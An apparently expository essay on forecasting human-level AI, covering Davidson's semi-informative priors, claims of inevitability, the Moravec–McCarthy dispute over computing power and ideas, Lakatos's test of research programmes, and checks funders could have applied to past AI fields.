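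Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule of succession to AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He counted each year since 1956 as a failed trial and got a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the rule also implies that the field's founders had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years as trials raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

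Davidson's remedy is to assume more failures at the start. If b is the number of these imaginary failures, alongside one imaginary success, the chance of failing in the next year is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). Multiplying such fractions for m years cancels everything except (b + n)/(b + n + m), so the chance of success within m years is

m / (b + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where b is 1. When b is 299, the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, and the cumulative chance reaches one half after 299 years. The table shows the chance of success in the ten years from 2026.

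| b | Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 (n = 70) | Counting from 2000 (n = 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 299 | 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The choice of b matters most. With b at 299, the chance of success within ten years was 3.2% in 1956, and seventy years of failure have lowered it only to 2.6%. An estimate this low therefore comes almost entirely from an initial belief that the problem was extremely hard.

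Davidson chose b, which sets the chance of success in the first year, by looking at other long projects. He listed eleven ambitious technologies and scientific goals that serious fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, though this list leaves out the fields that failed. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, when people did all the proving. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak.

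The choice of start date also assumes something about which past failures are informative. Davidson considered 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable at about that time. Counting from then treats earlier failures as uninformative. Someone could instead argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. Counting from that date with equal weight on every year gives a probability of about 0.2% by 2036. Davidson gave the ancient years much less weight because technology changed so slowly then.

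He also defined trials by research effort and computing power. His central assumptions gave a 4% chance of success by 2036 if a trial was a year, 8% if it was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had worked, and 15% if it was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system. Computing power was growing fastest, so it produced the most trials. But using it to define trials assumes that progress depends on computing power, which people dispute.

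Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress. He imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much research inputs have grown and that human-level AI has not arrived. That person would give the same answer whether the best program played noughts and crosses or had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the method makes no sense when people know what fraction of the way they have come. Nobody knows this for AI, but we have a great deal of evidence about what programs can do, so a figure such as 3% or 12% is only a starting point. The AI Futures Project's much higher estimates rest mainly on the kind of evidence Davidson excluded.

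### Claims that AI is inevitable

A long record can also make people too confident that AI is coming. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this confidence to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output to a general "Law of Acceleration", and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output soon stopped growing at the rate he had used.

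In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote that a technological "singularity" was inevitable and that how it would happen was unpredictable but unimportant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism in which each technology eventually levels off but a steeper successor takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

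Kurzweil's mechanism describes some of AI's history quite well, including the switch to new training methods when enlarging language models brought smaller gains. But nothing guarantees that a new method will replace one that has stalled. Airliners became faster for decades, but have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the weaker and more defensible claim that a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

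Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability reinforces itself. People who think somebody will build such a machine anyway have a reason to build it first, and their competition speeds up the work. They also argue that disputes about AI's future are more about philosophy and history than about technical facts. That is fair for claims about destiny but goes too far for forecasts like Marcus's, which tests could and did contradict.

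### Too little computing power

How much a field's past failures should count against it depends partly on their cause. Hans Moravec blamed weak computers. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations a second on a million-pixel image. A carefully written program on a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so by his estimate the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast. He compared AI to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and much easier with a strong one.

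McCarthy replied that a slow computer should still be able to do the job slowly. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he calculated from Moravec's figures that a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to make a machine see, he could demonstrate it on one picture.

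This was a good objection because nobody knew which operations to perform, but finding them took computing power too. Neural networks eventually learned them from examples. At 44 hours a picture, one pass through the 1.2 million photographs used to train the winning network of 2012 would have taken about 6,000 years. Moravec had argued in his essay that more power would let researchers compare methods by experiment, and this part of his case has held up best.

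Moravec's *Robot* (1998) explained why cheaper computers had not helped AI sooner. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers bought more and cheaper machines rather than faster ones, so each program still ran at about one million instructions a second. The main exception was chess, where programs ran on faster machines. If computing power was the obstacle, those thirty years were closer to one failed trial than to thirty, because most programs had about the same power throughout. Chess should also have advanced faster than the rest of AI, and it did. By 1998 AI programs had several hundred times as much power, and robots had begun to drive long distances.

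Moravec's forecasts were less impressive than his explanation. He recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his estimate of the brain's power rose from one trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s. He first thought a project on the scale of Apollo could provide enough computing power within about ten years, and later expected it in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. Graphics cards that cost a few thousand dollars now exceed 100 trillion operations a second, so his last hardware forecast was good. But Muehlhauser cites a 2015 calculation that, by Moravec's method, computing power equal to the brain's already cost only about $3 an hour to rent, and no program of the time could use it to hold an ordinary conversation. Muehlhauser gave such extrapolations little weight, partly because estimates of the brain's power differ by many orders of magnitude.

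Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a related conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In each field, researchers tried to build in human knowledge of the task, but general methods that used far more computation eventually did better. Sutton thinks researchers kept making this mistake because computing power hardly changes during one project, so adding human knowledge helps at first. The gains then level off while computers keep getting cheaper.

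Sutton's history is slightly too simple. Deep Blue also needed a hand-tuned formula for scoring positions, and more computation did not overcome the combinatorial explosion in the theorem provers of the 1950s. He recommends search and learning because they can use more computation, so his lesson is partly about ideas. A funder can use it to choose between methods, but not to predict when they will succeed.

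### Missing ideas

McCarthy thought that researchers lacked fundamental ideas. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If he was right, extra computing power should bring little progress until somebody has those ideas.

McCarthy gave a testable example, the poor play of Go programs. He thought they played badly because a player has to divide the board into parts, study each one and then consider how they interact, which nobody knew how to program. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining search with neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. Nobody had programmed the mechanism McCarthy thought was missing, though the networks may have learned something like it.

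In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether computers a thousand times faster, more facts in Cyc or bigger neural networks would produce human-level AI, and answered "No." He was right about Cyc. Computing power for AI has since grown far more than a thousandfold, and larger networks have achieved most of what he thought needed new ideas, including common-sense answers in ordinary language. They also needed some ideas he did not have, such as better ways to arrange their connections. AI has still not reached human level in every respect, so his answer could yet prove literally correct.

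The two explanations, weak computers and missing ideas, are compatible. McCarthy conceded in 1976 that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. A funder who blames weak computers should pay for larger experiments with known methods, while one who blames missing ideas should support many researchers with different approaches.

### A mistaken approach

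A field can also be slow because most of its researchers are working on the wrong thing. In a 1998 discussion on a site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec wrote that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" by trying to get full intelligence from "the conscious surface of human thought", when most of it is unconscious. On this view, neither more rules nor a faster computer to run them would have helped.

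In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge whether a research programme is making progress. He described a programme as a core of assumptions that its members will not give up, surrounded by others that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

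Symbolic AI passed this test for a while. After general problem solvers disappointed, Feigenbaum and others predicted that a program with enough rules about a narrow subject could match a specialist, and XCON did. Cyc did worse, because when it failed to start learning for itself, its developers mainly responded by adding more facts. Neural network research was progressive after 2020, when researchers used small models to forecast how well larger ones would predict text, and the forecasts were largely right.

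But a degenerating programme can recover. Neural networks had few new successes in the 1970s, and a funder who applied the test then would have preferred symbolic AI. Lakatos admitted that such programmes sometimes recover. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with a failing one, but that funders could refuse to pay for it. His critic Paul Feyerabend objected that the test can't guide decisions without a time limit. The objection is strong, but the test still gives funders a reason to ask researchers what they expect to happen next and to write down the answer.

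### What a funder could have checked

The simplest evidence of progress available while these fields were still struggling was improvement on a task that stayed the same. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the pressure for applications had led many people to redefine AI so that humans kept the hard parts. A fixed task makes such a change easier to spot. Chess programs, for example, played rated opponents, and their ratings rose through the 1970s.

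A fixed task can still make a program look better than it is if its builders chose the examples. DEC's formal test of XCON, for example, revealed little of the trouble the program later had with real orders. A funder could have picked new examples after the program was finished. The Georgetown translation program would have failed immediately if journalists had supplied the sentences.

Funders could also have asked whether a faster computer improves the same program's results or lowers its costs. A chess program can search deeper on a faster computer, but an expert system gains little because most of its cost is paying the people who write and correct its rules. The table applies these checks to five fields, using only what was known at the time.

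| Field | Gains on a fixed task | Beyond chosen examples | Gains from faster computers | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | None that ALPAC found | Poor | Small; correction by people was the main cost | Success with other methods |
| Neural networks, 1969 | Only with one adjustable layer | Poor | Small without a way to train more layers | Success after new training methods |
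| Chess, 1973 | Steady | Good; opponents chose their own moves | Large | Beat the champion in 1997 |
| Speech recognition, 1976 | Large | Only sentences the builders had allowed for | Large | Home dictation in the 1990s |
| Expert systems, 1987 | Good in narrow areas | Unreliable | Small | The market collapsed |

Chess, which Lighthill found discouraging, does well on these checks, and so, on balance, does speech recognition, which DARPA stopped funding. Expert systems do badly. But the checks would also have led a funder to give up on translation and neural networks, because they measure how well a method is doing and cannot show whether another method would reach the goal.

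Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar distinguish between whether a type of program can represent a solution and whether anyone can train it to find one. This distinction would have helped people judge neural networks in 1969, when two-layer networks could represent solutions that nobody could train them to find. That suggests the method was immature more than hopeless.

It is easy to pick good checks after learning which fields succeeded. *AI prediction case study 1* warns that hindsight makes people think events were inevitable and that those involved should have foreseen them. Muehlhauser tried to correct for this by asking which sceptics would have persuaded him in the 1960s. He thinks Dreyfus would have, though Muehlhauser might never have read a critique of computer science by a philosopher in the tradition of Heidegger. An earlier critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that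 Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal mathematics ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser replies that the theorem would then seem to rule out intelligent brains too. Taube was right that the programs of his day were not close to human intelligence, but a funder who checked his reasoning would have had little reason to believe him.
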